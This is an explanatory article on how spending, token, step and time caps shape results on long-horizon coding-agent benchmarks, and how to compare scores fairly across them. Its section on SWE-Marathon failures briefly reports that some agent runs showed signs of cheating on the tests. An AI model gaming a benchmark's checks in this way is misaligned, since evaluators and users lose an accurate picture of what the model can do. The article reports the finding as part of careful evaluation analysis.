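# Budgets in long-horizon coding benchmarks: why they are large and how to compare results fairly

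## How coding agents are tested and what a test run uses

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks, each with an automatic check, that researchers use to compare AI systems. Early benchmarks were small. HumanEval, from 2021, has 164 handwritten problems, and a model answers each by writing one short function in a single reply. In current benchmarks, an AI system works in a real software project for minutes or hours, and occasionally weeks, reading and changing files and running the program. Model providers charge for the text a model reads and writes, so whoever runs the benchmark has to decide how much one attempt may use. This limit is the attempt's budget. On most coding benchmarks it has been a few dollars. Long-horizon benchmarks, whose tasks would take a human programmer days, weeks or months, have allowed far more, up to thousands of dollars.

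### Agents, harnesses and tokens

A language model can only produce text, so to open a file or run a test it needs a harness (called a "scaffold" in many papers), the software that carries out the model's commands and returns the results. The harness sends the model a description of the task. The model replies with a command, such as a search for a word in the project, and the harness runs it and sends back the output. Each round is called a step, or turn, and the loop continues until the model submits its work or the harness stops it. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) uses the word "agent" for a language model that takes actions and receives feedback in a loop like this. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task.

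Harnesses differ in how much they do for the model. SWE-agent, built by Yang and colleagues, shows at most 100 lines of a file at a time, rejects edits that contain syntax errors, and shortens all but the five most recent outputs to a single line each. Some of the same researchers later wrote a much simpler harness, mini-SWE-agent (version 2.3.0), which gives the model only the standard Linux command line and adds every step to the end of the conversation. The SWE-bench team compares models inside this one harness so that differences in results reflect the model and not the harness.

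A token is the unit of text in which a model reads and writes, usually a short word or a piece of a longer one. Providers set prices per million tokens. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8.

The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. The two models in Yang and colleagues' main experiments had windows of 128,000 and 200,000 tokens; by 2026 several of the models that Desai and colleagues tested had windows of a million. Many software projects are too large even for that. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the best-known benchmark for coding agents, uses projects that average 438,000 lines of code, or more than two million tokens at only five tokens a line, so an agent has to search for the few files relevant to its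 task.

The model also keeps no memory between steps, so the harness has to resend the whole conversation each time. If every step adds 2,000 tokens, the conversation is 60,000 tokens long after 30 steps, but the model has read 930,000 tokens in total, because it read 2,000 at the first step, 4,000 at the second and so on. The research group Epoch AI explains in *SWE-bench Verified*, its page on one version of that benchmark, that token use grows with the square of the number of calls to the model.

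### One bug fix, from issue to hidden tests

One SWE-bench task comes from a small bug in the web framework Django, whose username check accepted names that ended in a line break. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) prints both the issue and the fix. The agent receives both the text of the issue, which is a user's report titled "UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames", and a copy of Django from before the fix.

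The rest of the run would roughly follow the usual pattern in the logs that Yang and colleagues studied. The agent first reproduces the bug by writing and running a small script that passes the validator a name ending in a line break, which the validator accepts. It then searches the project for "UsernameValidator" and opens the file it finds, validators.py. The rule for valid names is a pattern that ends in a dollar sign, which in Python matches at the end of the text but also just before a final line break. The agent replaces the dollar sign with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end. It does this in two places, because Django has one validator for plain English letters and another for letters of all alphabets. It runs the script again, confirms that the validator now rejects the name, and submits the fix. Among the runs in which Yang and colleagues' agent solved its task, the median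 length was 12 steps and the median cost was $1.21.

The agent submits a patch, a list of lines to remove and lines to add. The benchmark's software applies the patch to the project and runs two groups of hidden, or held-out, tests, which the agent does not see. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed; one here would check that the validator rejects a name containing a line break. Pass-to-pass tests pass before the change and must still pass after it, which catches fixes that break something else. The task counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes.

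Hiding the tests stops an agent from writing code to fit them, but it can also make a task unfair. OpenAI gives the example of a task from Pylint, a program that checks Python code, where the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue. A programmer who fixed the bug correctly but gave the function a different name would fail.

### SWE-bench and its successors

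To build SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 GitHub pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the accepted ones that resolved a reported issue and included changes to the tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change, and dropped cases where the software would not install or no test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks. The average issue is 195 words long, and the average human fix changes 33 lines in 1.7 files. Much of the difficulty is finding those lines among about 3,000 files.

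When models first attempted these tasks, a search program picked out files that looked relevant, and the model wrote its patch in one reply. Yang and colleagues later put the cost of this method at 13 to 25 cents. On a subset of 300 tasks, their own agent, which ran commands and read the results in a loop, cost eight to thirteen times as much. In 2024, this loop already accounted for most of the agent's cost, though runs were only a dozen or two dozen steps long.

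OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in the same year. Experienced programmers reviewed 1,699 of the tasks for it, and OpenAI kept 500 whose descriptions and tests seemed sound. Most take a person less than an hour. *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a results page from the model-testing company Vals AI, lists 194 tasks that take under 15 minutes, 261 that take between 15 minutes and an hour, and only three that take more than four hours. The benchmark has since stopped being a good measure. Vals AI no longer runs it on new models because scores have saturated, and OpenAI found many flawed tests and clear signs that models had been trained on the tasks. One model recited the username fix when given only its task number.

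Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, built SWE-Bench Pro as a harder successor. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, including private code that Scale AI bought from startups. Each task is based on two consecutive versions of a project, the newer of which fixes a bug or adds a feature. The team excluded trivial edits of up to ten lines, and the average reference fix has 107 lines in 4.1 files. Human writers added a list of requirements to each issue and, where the tests depend on them, the names of functions and classes. This was meant to prevent failures like the one in Pylint, but some remained. OpenAI first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement for Verified, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit that estimated that about 30% of the tasks were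 broken.

### The limits in dollars, steps and tokens

A cap is the most that a run may use. Yang and colleagues capped spending at $4 per task, citing their own budget, and when a run went over, the harness submitted whatever edits existed. Setups with mini-SWE-agent often cap steps instead. EvalScope, a testing toolkit that includes a version of mini-SWE-agent for SWE-bench Verified, allows 250 steps per task and 60 seconds per command by default, and AISBench's *SWE-Bench Pro User Guide* starts from the same 250 steps. Vals AI allowed 150 steps in its 2025 tests with the older SWE-agent. Epoch AI caps tokens at 2 million that the provider has to process afresh, plus 20 million that it has already processed and can reread from storage. It has seen models reach these limits only in unusual cases, such as an agent stuck in a loop.

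Actual spending on these short tasks is low. The ten highest-ranked models on Vals AI's page cost from 2 cents to $2.05 per task and use from about half a million to 1.1 million tokens. Nine of the ten take less than 15 minutes per task.

SWE-Bench Pro's published runs combined long tasks with small budgets. Deng and colleagues write that the tasks may take a professional software engineer hours to days. Their evaluation settings allow 50 turns, and the runs behind their detailed analysis also have a $2 cost limit, which they attribute to limited computing resources. In an October note in the SWE-Bench Pro code repository, Scale AI confirmed both figures for the paper's runs and wrote that the restriction "limits the model performance". The $2 limit was half of what SWE-agent had in 2024, although the fixes were more than three times as long. An agent that must find, read, edit and test code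 in four files can use up 50 turns with only a few mistakes.

An agent can read in seconds what takes a person half an hour, so human hours do not convert into agent steps at a fixed rate, and the mismatch alone does not prove that the cap prevented any model from solving a task. Scale AI considered the problem serious enough to rerun the benchmark with 250 turns and no cost limit, and its project page lists those later results. Most figures in the paper's main results table match that page after rounding, so they probably come from the longer runs, although the paper's text still gives 50 turns as the maximum. Quoting a SWE-Bench Pro result accurately therefore requires knowing which limit applied to it.

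### Tasks the size of a whole program

In SWE-bench and SWE-Bench Pro, the agent changes a working project. In 2026, several groups published benchmarks that require it to produce a whole program or product, or something close to one. *LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) started from 958 university programming assignments and 50 workflows from real research and engineering. Assignments that a current agent already handled well or that were hard to grade consistently were removed. This left 20 tasks, some of which involve building a program from nothing. The tasks average more than 15,000 lines of code and would take an expert over 1,000 minutes. The paper gives 228 lines and 207 minutes for Terminal-Bench 2, a popular set of command-line tasks.

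Other benchmarks set larger tasks. SWE-Marathon consists of 20 projects, such as building a C compiler or a copy of the chat service Slack. In MirrorCode, from Epoch AI and the evaluation organization METR, the agent rebuilds an existing program without access to its source code. ProgramBench sets a similar task.

Held-out tests are harder to use fairly on long tasks. Engineers test their work throughout a long project, and an agent without that feedback would need instructions that spell out every detail. Most SWE-Marathon tasks therefore include some visible checks, which the agent can run any number of times, while a stricter held-out set decides the result.

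Long-horizon benchmarks also have much larger budgets. Epoch AI, in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), puts the cap on many existing benchmarks at around $1 to $10 per task, with runs lasting minutes or at most hours, and reports a single MirrorCode run that cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days. The table below allows only a rough comparison because the caps are in different units and the human time estimates vary in quality. For SWE-Marathon, the people who wrote each task estimated its length, whereas "hours to days" is Deng and colleagues' general description of SWE-Bench Pro.

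| Benchmark | Task | Estimated human time | Cap per run | Spend per run | Source for spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with SWE-agent in 2024 | Fix one GitHub issue | Mostly under an hour, judging by the Verified subset | $4 | $1.21 (median of solved runs) | Yang and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Verified, with mini-SWE-agent in 2026 | Fix one GitHub issue from a reviewed set | Under an hour for 455 of 500 tasks | Often 250 steps | $1.29 and 1.09 million tokens (top-ranked model) | Vals AI |
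| SWE-Bench Pro | Fix a bug or add a feature across several files | Hours to days | $2 and 50 turns; later 250 turns and no dollar cap | About $2 at most under the first limits | Deng and colleagues |
| SWE-Marathon | Build or port a whole program or product, or complete a large technical project | 40 to 400 hours | 2 to 10 hours, depending on the task | 27.2 million tokens on average | Desai and colleagues |
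| MirrorCode | Rebuild an existing program without its source code | Weeks to months for the hardest programs | High enough to permit a $2,600 run | $2,600 over 19 days for one of the largest tasks | Epoch AI |

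## Caps, spending and the decision to stop

A run can spend far less than its cap. SWE-agent's median solved run used $1.21 of the $4 allowed. A $40 cap would not have changed that run, because the agent had already submitted a correct fix and stopped.

A cap is binding when it ends a run that the agent would otherwise have continued. In that case the run costs the full amount of the cap. Otherwise it costs whatever the agent had spent when it stopped by itself. The same $4 cap may bind on a hard task and make no difference on an easy one.

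Leaving crashes aside, a run ends when the agent submits work that passes the tests, submits work that fails them, or is stopped by the harness at the cap. A higher cap can help only the runs that the harness stopped. An agent that submits a broken program with most of its budget left has misjudged when to stop, and a larger budget would not correct that. In a sample of 526 failed SWE-Marathon runs, Desai and colleagues attributed 40 failures (8%) to the agent quitting too early. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's harness, the share was 15%. Voluntary stopping also matters when interpreting ProgramBench results.

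Some runs that reach a cap would have failed anyway. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague where a code repository was. It asked the wrong person, then spent 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply, and it would probably have spent any extra turns the same way.

Average spend is a poor guide to whether a cap cuts runs short. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and a $4 cap. Ninety tasks cost 50 cents each, and the other ten reach the cap. The average is only 85 cents, but the cap stopped work on a tenth of the tasks, probably the hardest ones. Readers need the number of runs that ended at the cap to detect this.

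### Dollars, tokens, steps and hours

Wang and colleagues list loop iterations, tool calls, tokens and clock time as separate components of a run's length. A system can use little of one and a lot of another. The Kotlin programming language's website has a leaderboard, updated on 20 November 2026, that shows the average resources each combination of harness and model uses per task. Five of its top ten entries are below.

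| Harness and model | Tasks solved | Dollars | Million tokens | Steps | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 5.5 | 75.3% | 0.84 | 1.42 | 24 | 9.2 |
| Codex with GPT 6 Astra | 70.7% | 3.13 | 1.77 | 29 | 6.2 |
| Junie with Opus 5.5 and GPT 6 Luna | 69.7% | 0.35 | 1.13 | 82 | 9.3 |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 67.7% | 0.08 | 5.01 | 57 | 9.2 |
| OpenCode with Kimi K3 | 66.7% | 1.75 | 3.66 | 63 | 16.6 |

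If an agent's average is above a cap, that cap would have stopped at least some of its runs. This applies even to caps that might look reasonable for these tasks, such as $1, 2 million tokens, 50 steps or 10 minutes.

A dollar cap favours cheap models. The average task costs about $0.08 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and more than $3 with GPT 6 Astra, although Astra solves slightly more tasks. What a dollar buys also changes over time. Anthropic charges $8 per million fresh input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, down from $10 and $50 for the previous version (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). The same dollar cap therefore buys 25% more tokens than it did before the release, so part of any improvement under that cap could come from the price cut.

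A token cap doesn't account for price, so it favours models that use few tokens, even if each token is expensive, over cheap models that reach a solution by reading a great deal. With a cap of 2 million tokens, Astra's average run would fit, but the DeepSeek agent's average run, at 5 million, would exceed it. Companies also split text into tokens differently, so the same file can use more of the cap for one model than for another.

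A step cap penalises agents that work in small steps. If one agent opens five files with a single command and another opens them one at a time, the second uses five steps to get the same information. Junie averages 82 steps per task, more than three times as many as Claude Code with Opus 5.5, but it uses fewer tokens and costs less than half as much. A 50-step cap would stop many of Junie's runs for a reason that has little to do with their cost. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, a report on the security company Endor Labs' own test of coding agents, gives about 42 tool calls per task for Fable 5.1 and about 75 for Opus 5. Opus 5 scored lower even with the extra calls, and a cap of 50 would have widened the gap. What the cap counts also matters, because some harnesses let a model make several tool calls in one step.

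A time limit covers the time a model takes to generate text, the time a request waits for a busy server, and the time the project's own tests take to run. The company that hosts a model can therefore affect its score. In SWE-Marathon, Desai and colleagues ran the Kimi, DeepSeek, GLM and MiniMax models through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to other companies' servers. A slow server would have left those models less time to work. Endor Labs reports that frequent timeouts weakened an initially strong result for the earlier Fable 5.0.

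Paying for faster generation helps an agent under a time limit but hurts it under a dollar cap. Franzen reports that Anthropic's fast mode generates tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly at double the price. In a four-hour run, the model might generate text for three hours and the tests run for one. Fast mode at its top speed would cut the total to 2.2 hours, so the run would finish within a three-hour limit that it would otherwise exceed. Under a dollar cap, fast mode would halve the number of tokens the agent could afford.

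### The budget curve

The budget curve plots the share of tasks solved against the budget allowed. Let T be the spend at which a system submits a correct solution in a given run, with T infinite if it never would. The solve rate at budget B is then

F(B) = P(T ≤ B),

the probability that the system needs no more than B. T differs from run to run even on the same task, because a model's choices are partly random. The curve can only stay level or rise as B grows, since a run that succeeds within $10 also succeeds within $100. It levels off at the share of runs that would succeed with no cap at all, which may be well below 100%.

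A benchmark with a single cap shows how systems perform at only one budget. Suppose system A solves 40% of tasks at $5 and 45% at $500, while system B solves 20% at $5 and 70% at $500. The benchmark would correctly rank A first with a $5 cap and B first with a $500 cap.

Models with equal solve rates can also differ in how many runs they would solve under a lower cap. In results from the web-framework project Ruby on Rails (2026), Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 each solved 58 of 63 runs, but Fable 5.1 spent $75 in total, an average of $1.19 per run, while Opus 5 spent $120, an average of $1.90. With a cap of around $1.50 per run, Fable 5.1 would probably have solved more runs than Opus 5. We can't be sure from the averages alone, because a few very expensive runs could account for much of Opus 5's total.

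Raising a cap is different from raising a model's effort setting. Many models have this setting, which controls how much they reason, and a higher setting usually costs more. Vals AI ran Opus 5 at five effort settings on Vibe Code Bench, a set of programming tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* gives the scores as 76.7% at the lowest setting, 82% at the next and 89.8% at "high", then 88.3% and 88.4% at the two most expensive. Vals AI found that the top settings tended to produce more complex solutions, which contained errors more often. The drop of about one and a half points could be chance, but the extra spending did not improve the score. These results are consistent with the rule that a budget curve never falls, because the effort setting changes how the agent behaves from its first step and each setting therefore has its own budget curve.

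### Cutting a long run short afterwards

If the harness logs the spend at every step, researchers can often use runs with a high cap to work out the results under lower caps, which saves the expense of running the benchmark separately at each one. Suppose an agent attempts one task five times with a $100 cap. Three runs submit correct programs, after spending $8, $30 and $70. One submits a broken program after $20, and one is still working when the harness stops it at $100. The solve rate is 20% at a $10 cap, 40% at $50 and 60% at $100, and the same five runs give the rate at any other cap up to $100.

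For caps above $100, the logs give only a range for the solve rate. The broken submission would still have failed, but the unfinished run might have succeeded at $101 or never. With no cap, the solve rate in this sample would have been either 60% or 80%. Statisticians call the unfinished run censored because we know only that its T is greater than $100. Learning more would require continuing the run from a saved copy of its files and conversation.

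The method depends on the agent behaving the same way under either cap up to the point of the cut. This is plausible if the agent is not told the cap or how much of it remains, but an agent that knows its budget may pace itself differently. An agent told it has $100 may spend the first $15 reading the specification and designing the program. If its log is cut at $10, it contains no working code, and the run counts as a failure. The same agent, told it had $10, might have written a simple version at once and passed, so the recovered curve is too low at small budgets. The curve can also be too high, if a tight limit would make the agent rush and submit work that it would otherwise have tested. Researchers can check for either problem by running a few tasks with a real low cap and comparing the results with those from the shortened logs.

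In the example, a run counts as solved only once the agent submits. A harness can instead grade whatever files exist when the run reaches the cap, as SWE-agent did in 2024. A run stopped at $10 may then pass even if the agent would have kept testing until $30. The recovered curve can also fall as the budget rises, because an agent may have a working program at $10, start reorganising it, and have a broken one at $15. Recovering the curve under this rule requires saving the files at regular intervals and testing each copy.

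Cutting runs by elapsed time adds another difficulty, because the logged times depend on how quickly the servers responded during the test. A curve plotted against hours may not hold for another provider or even another week.

### SWE-Marathon and its undisclosed time limits

SWE-Marathon limits every task by clock time. Desai and colleagues tested 13 combinations of harness and model on its 20 tasks, five times each, for a total of 1,300 runs. Six were commercial products such as Claude Code and Codex, and seven used Terminus 2, an open-source harness that works with any model. No combination passed more than 30% of its runs.

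The team gave each task a time limit of 2 to 10 hours, based on how hard it expected the task to be. The tasks were estimated to take a human 40 to 400 hours, so if shorter tasks got shorter limits, agents had between a fortieth and a twentieth of the estimated human time. As with SWE-Bench Pro, that ratio alone does not show that the limits were too tight.

The analysis of failures gives better evidence. It covers 746 failed runs on ten of the tasks and leaves out the product clones, such as the copy of Slack. The team set aside 141 runs in which the software crashed before the agent did anything, and 79 whose logs were too unclear to classify. GPT-5.5 read the logs of the other 526 and assigned a cause to each. The largest group, 219 runs, had submitted code that did not work. Another 165, or 31.4% of the 526, ran out of time without delivering a clean submission. More runs may have hit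 the time limit, because any run with signs of cheating was counted as cheating even if it also ran out of time.

A large minority of the failed runs ran out of time, but it is much less certain that more time would have turned them into passes. Some agents were making no progress. One Terminus 2 run made 877 identical tool calls in a row, and Desai and colleagues link this kind of repetition to runs that sat idle until time ran out. In a separate count, Terminus 2 accounted for 63 of 83 timeouts, which is more than its share, since it was used in just over half of the combinations. It was also the most repetitive harness, with 32% of its tool calls duplicating an earlier call in the same run, against 4% in Claude Code. Desai and colleagues suggest that this duplication accounts for part of the timeouts. Runs that used more tokens did not pass more often.

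Timeouts and technical faults can also look alike in a log. If a server stops responding for an hour, the run may end at the time limit even though the agent had little chance to work. In *SWE-Marathon-Ext*, a follow-up in which agents build 12 business applications from scratch, Chauhan, Varia and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two in the audit that all 288 runs had to pass.

SWE-Marathon follows Terminal-Bench in not telling agents how long they have. Desai and colleagues list this as a limitation, since an agent told whether it has two hours or ten can plan its searching, testing and cleanup accordingly. An agent without that information may be halfway through rewriting a module when time runs out. Some of the 165 timeouts may have happened this way, when the agent could have delivered something simpler in the time available.

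FrontierSWE, which Proximal Labs published in April 2026, discloses the time budget to agents. It has 17 multi-hour tasks in areas such as implementation, performance and research. Disclosure is closer to ordinary work, where programmers know their deadlines, and it makes the benchmark a test of planning as well as programming. Hiding the limit, as SWE-Marathon does, makes the logs easier to analyze. Its agents cannot pace themselves by a limit they don't know, so researchers can cut the logs at two or four hours and get a fair estimate of the results under a shorter hidden limit. The same cut on a FrontierSWE run would be misleading, because the agent had planned for the full time. The two benchmarks have different tasks, so comparing their scores would not show how much disclosure matters. Measuring that would require runs on the same tasks under the same limits, with and without disclosure,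 which Desai and colleagues leave to future work.

### A cap raised from 70 to 100 tool calls

In late 2026, the technology publication VentureBeat raised a cap in a small bug-fixing test. The details come from a Romanian article by Playtech, *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI*. VentureBeat introduced five kinds of fault into a program of about 8,400 lines that it uses to process survey responses. Four models received the same five bug reports and had three attempts at each, with at most 70 tool calls per attempt. The table gives the number of successful attempts out of three.

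| Fault | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple bug, with cause and symptom in the same place | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Extra spaces left in answers, which distorted the percentages | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Respondents with one blank field wrongly removed | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Two independent bugs | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two bugs that masked each other | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
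| Total out of 15 | 10 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Total cost | about $89 | about $29 | about $10 | about $1 |

In a second round, VentureBeat raised the limit from 70 calls to 100. Opus 5.5 passed 10 attempts instead of 9, and its cost rose from about $29 to about $33. That matched Fable 5.2's result at less than half the cost, although Fable had achieved its 10 passes with the 70-call limit.

One extra pass in 15 is very weak evidence that the higher cap helped. If Opus 5.5 had a 60% chance of passing each attempt and the cap made no difference, a second set of 15 attempts would still beat the first about 43% of the time. To reliably detect a rise from 60% to 67%, VentureBeat would have needed roughly 800 attempts under each cap. The five faults also came from a single program, so even thousands of repeats would provide little evidence about other software.

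Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 failed mostly by submitting wrong fixes, not by reaching the 70-call cap, so raising the cap could have rescued only a few attempts. Consistent with this, the cost rose by only about 14% when the cap rose by 43%. If every attempt had used the full allowance, the cost would have risen by at least 43%, and probably more, because later calls resend a longer conversation.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash mostly failed by reaching the cap, so it is the model most likely to gain from a higher one. It would also have been the cheapest to test again, since its 15 attempts cost about $1 in total. The best experiment would have been to resume the attempts that stopped at call 70 and let them run to call 100, because any new pass would then have come from the extra calls rather than a luckier start.

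## The argument that large software tasks need large budgets

VentureBeat's higher cap made little difference on small bug fixes. The case for budgets of hundreds or thousands of dollars concerns much larger tasks, and it goes like this:

1. Larger programs take more steps to write and check.
2. Spending grows at least in proportion to the number of steps.
3. If the cap is below the least that a successful run could cost, the score will be close to zero however capable the model is.
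4. A low-cap score on large tasks therefore measures the cap and not the model.

The fourth statement is a conclusion, so it holds only as far as the other three do.

### Program size and the number of steps

*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026), a study of agents that hand parts of a task to other agents, used four long-horizon benchmarks and added SWE-bench Verified for comparison. The long-horizon tasks require far more code. Tasks in LoopsBench, the most demanding of the four, involve about 26,800 lines, while the average human fix in SWE-bench changes 33 lines.

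An agent can write hundreds of lines of code in one step, but checking them takes many steps. After each failed test, the agent has to find the cause, edit the code and run the test again, and in a large program a change to one component can break another. Desai and colleagues cite research on human programmers in which effort grew faster than the size of the software.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, studied agents on 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks. Its paper *More compute, more capability* compares the time each task would take a skilled human with the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve it. The relationship is roughly a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. Wasteful runs can't be the main explanation for this increase,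 because the comparison uses only the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task.

AISI also gives a rule of thumb that a one-minute task needs thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. These figures rise faster than AISI's own fitted trend. Even if tokens grew in proportion to task length (an exponent of 1), a 40-hour week would need only 40 times as many as an hour, which turns a few million into a few hundred million at most. The data are good evidence that longer tasks need more tokens, but they are a poor basis for setting the budget of any particular week-long task.

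The link is weak on shorter tasks. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The rank correlation between programmers' difficulty ratings and token use was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. Of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour.

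The narrow range of task lengths probably explains much of this. Nearly all SWE-bench Verified tasks take a person between a few minutes and a few hours. Token use is also noisy. When the same model ran the same task four times, the run that used the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest. That much noise can hide the difference between a ten-minute task and an hour-long one, but not between an hour-long task and a month-long one.

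### Context replay and compaction

Most of what an agent spends goes on rereading, because the harness resends the conversation at every step. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models a task as a chain of steps that each add k tokens. Leaving out the task statement, the total that the model reads over n steps is

k + 2k + … + nk = kn(n + 1)/2.

If a run has 1,000 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, the run adds only 1 million new tokens, but the model reads about 500 million because it rereads the earlier context at every step. This rereading is called context replay.

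Compaction limits the growth. When the conversation passes a set length, the harness has the model write a summary, replaces the older steps with it and continues. If this keeps the context near 100,000 tokens, the model reads about 100,000 tokens at each further step, however long the run has lasted. The table uses the same 1,000 new tokens per step.

| Steps | New material | Read with full replay | Read with context held at 100,000 |
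|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 million | 5 million | 5 million |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 500 million | 95 million |
| 10,000 | 10 million | 50 billion | 995 million |

Full replay would be impossible in the last row because the conversation would be ten times as long as a million-token context window. A harness that summarizes its context to 10,000 tokens whenever it reaches 100,000 would read fewer tokens than the last column shows, since its context would average about 55,000 tokens. With compaction, total reading grows linearly with the number of steps instead of quadratically, and linear growth is enough to support the argument that large tasks need large budgets.

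Published logs are consistent with this argument. Across SWE-Marathon, Desai and colleagues counted 36.3 billion input tokens and 192.7 million output tokens, so output made up about 0.5% of the total. They attribute most of the input to context replay. The median run used 7.6 million tokens and the largest used 877.4 million. Providers discount text they have recently processed, but Bai and colleagues found that input still accounted for most of the cost after the discount.

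SWE-Bench Pro provides a rough check on the growth rate. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) used their own logs to convert the benchmark's usual limits into tokens, which gave a range of 473,000 to 16 million. The upper figure corresponds to 250 turns, and the lower one probably corresponds to the original 50-turn limit. If so, five times as many turns used 34 times as many tokens, compared with about 25 times under the formula for full replay.

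The claim about spending holds for a given agent and may fail between agents, as Junie's many cheap steps on the Kotlin leaderboard showed.

Compaction makes long runs affordable, but it can do harm, because a summary may leave out something the agent needs later. Terminus 2 summarized its context in 71 SWE-Marathon runs, and none of them passed, compared with 8.9% of its other runs. At 8.9%, about six of the 71 would have passed. Part of the gap is surely due to selection, since only long runs need a summary and long runs are often going badly.

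### MirrorCode

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* is the clearest test of what agents can do with a large budget. In each task, the agent has to write a new version of one of 25 programs, which include Unix utilities, interpreters, and tools for bioinformatics and cryptography, in a specified programming language. The agent gets the documentation and some example tests, and it can run the original program with any input. It cannot read the source code or use the internet, so it has to design the whole program itself rather than translate the original piece by piece.

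Each program has hundreds to thousands of tests, and the new version has to print exactly what the original prints. On average, 34% of a program's tests are hidden from the agent. A task counts as solved only if every test passes. Epoch AI scores the submitted code on a separate system that doesn't have the original program, so a submission that calls the original will fail.

The agent works in a simple harness with a command line, a file editor, a tool for submitting its work, and a tool that runs the visible tests without ending the run. It can use the test tool without limit, so it can keep finding and fixing mistakes for days. Compaction lets the run continue beyond the length of the context window.

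For the results published in June 2026, Epoch AI set no time limit and allowed 1 billion tokens per attempt on all but the large programs. Its leaderboard now covers the 15 medium and large programs, each in two languages. Each task gets three attempts, and each attempt is limited to 10 billion tokens and seven days. The token limit is about 11 times what the largest SWE-Marathon run used. The seven-day limit would have stopped the 19-day run that cost $2,600.

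Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate at the June launch, at 56%. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports rates of 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and says that failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) quotes figures from the benchmark's developers showing that, across all models, 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run and four more had a run above 99%. Ruff, which checks and formats Python code, was the hardest program for the models.

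The best-documented success is the rebuilding of gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, and the result passed all but one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both rebuilt gotree in several languages, for $100 to $400.

Reports differ on whether any model has reimplemented the largest programs. Clark quotes the developers as saying that Opus 4.7 reimplemented pkl, a configuration language with 61,000 lines of code, while The Decoder reports that no model solved any large task. Both could be true if the developers count a near-perfect version as a reimplementation, as they do for gotree. Line count is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Clark gives 87,000 lines for qsv_select, which only selects and reorders columns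 in a data file. That count probably includes the whole toolkit that qsv_select belongs to.

The target programs are mostly open source, so the models have probably seen the original code in training. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs of memorization. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no signs of it and failed to rebuild some that did. Memorization was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for success, but it could still have raised the solve rate, and Epoch AI does not rule this out. It may also have lowered costs, because an agent needs less trial and error if its model has memorized part of a program's structure. If so, $251 is too low an estimate for an unfamiliar program of the same size.

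### A C compiler built in 2,000 sessions

Anthropic's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes an even more expensive project, in which 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. Over two weeks, they used 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens, at a cost of just under $20,000. The resulting 100,000-line compiler can build the Linux operating system for three types of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

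The agents wrote about 1,400 tokens for every line in the finished program. A line of code is perhaps ten tokens long, so over 99% of the output was something else, such as commands, reasoning, notes and code that an agent later replaced. A budget based only on the length of the final program would have been far too small.

The work took nearly 2,000 separate sessions, at an average of about $10 each. Every session started with an empty context. The agent read the project's notes and progress files, claimed a piece of work by creating a text file, did it, merged the result into the shared code and ended the session. The harness then started another one. This approach is an alternative to compaction that keeps the project's memory in files.

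So the average session cost no more than a run on an ordinary benchmark. A $10 cap on each session would have interrupted the more expensive ones, but the next session could have continued from whatever was already in the shared code. A $10 cap on the whole project would have paid for only one of the 2,000 sessions. The argument for large budgets is about the total available for a task, which a benchmark could split across many small runs if the files carried over.

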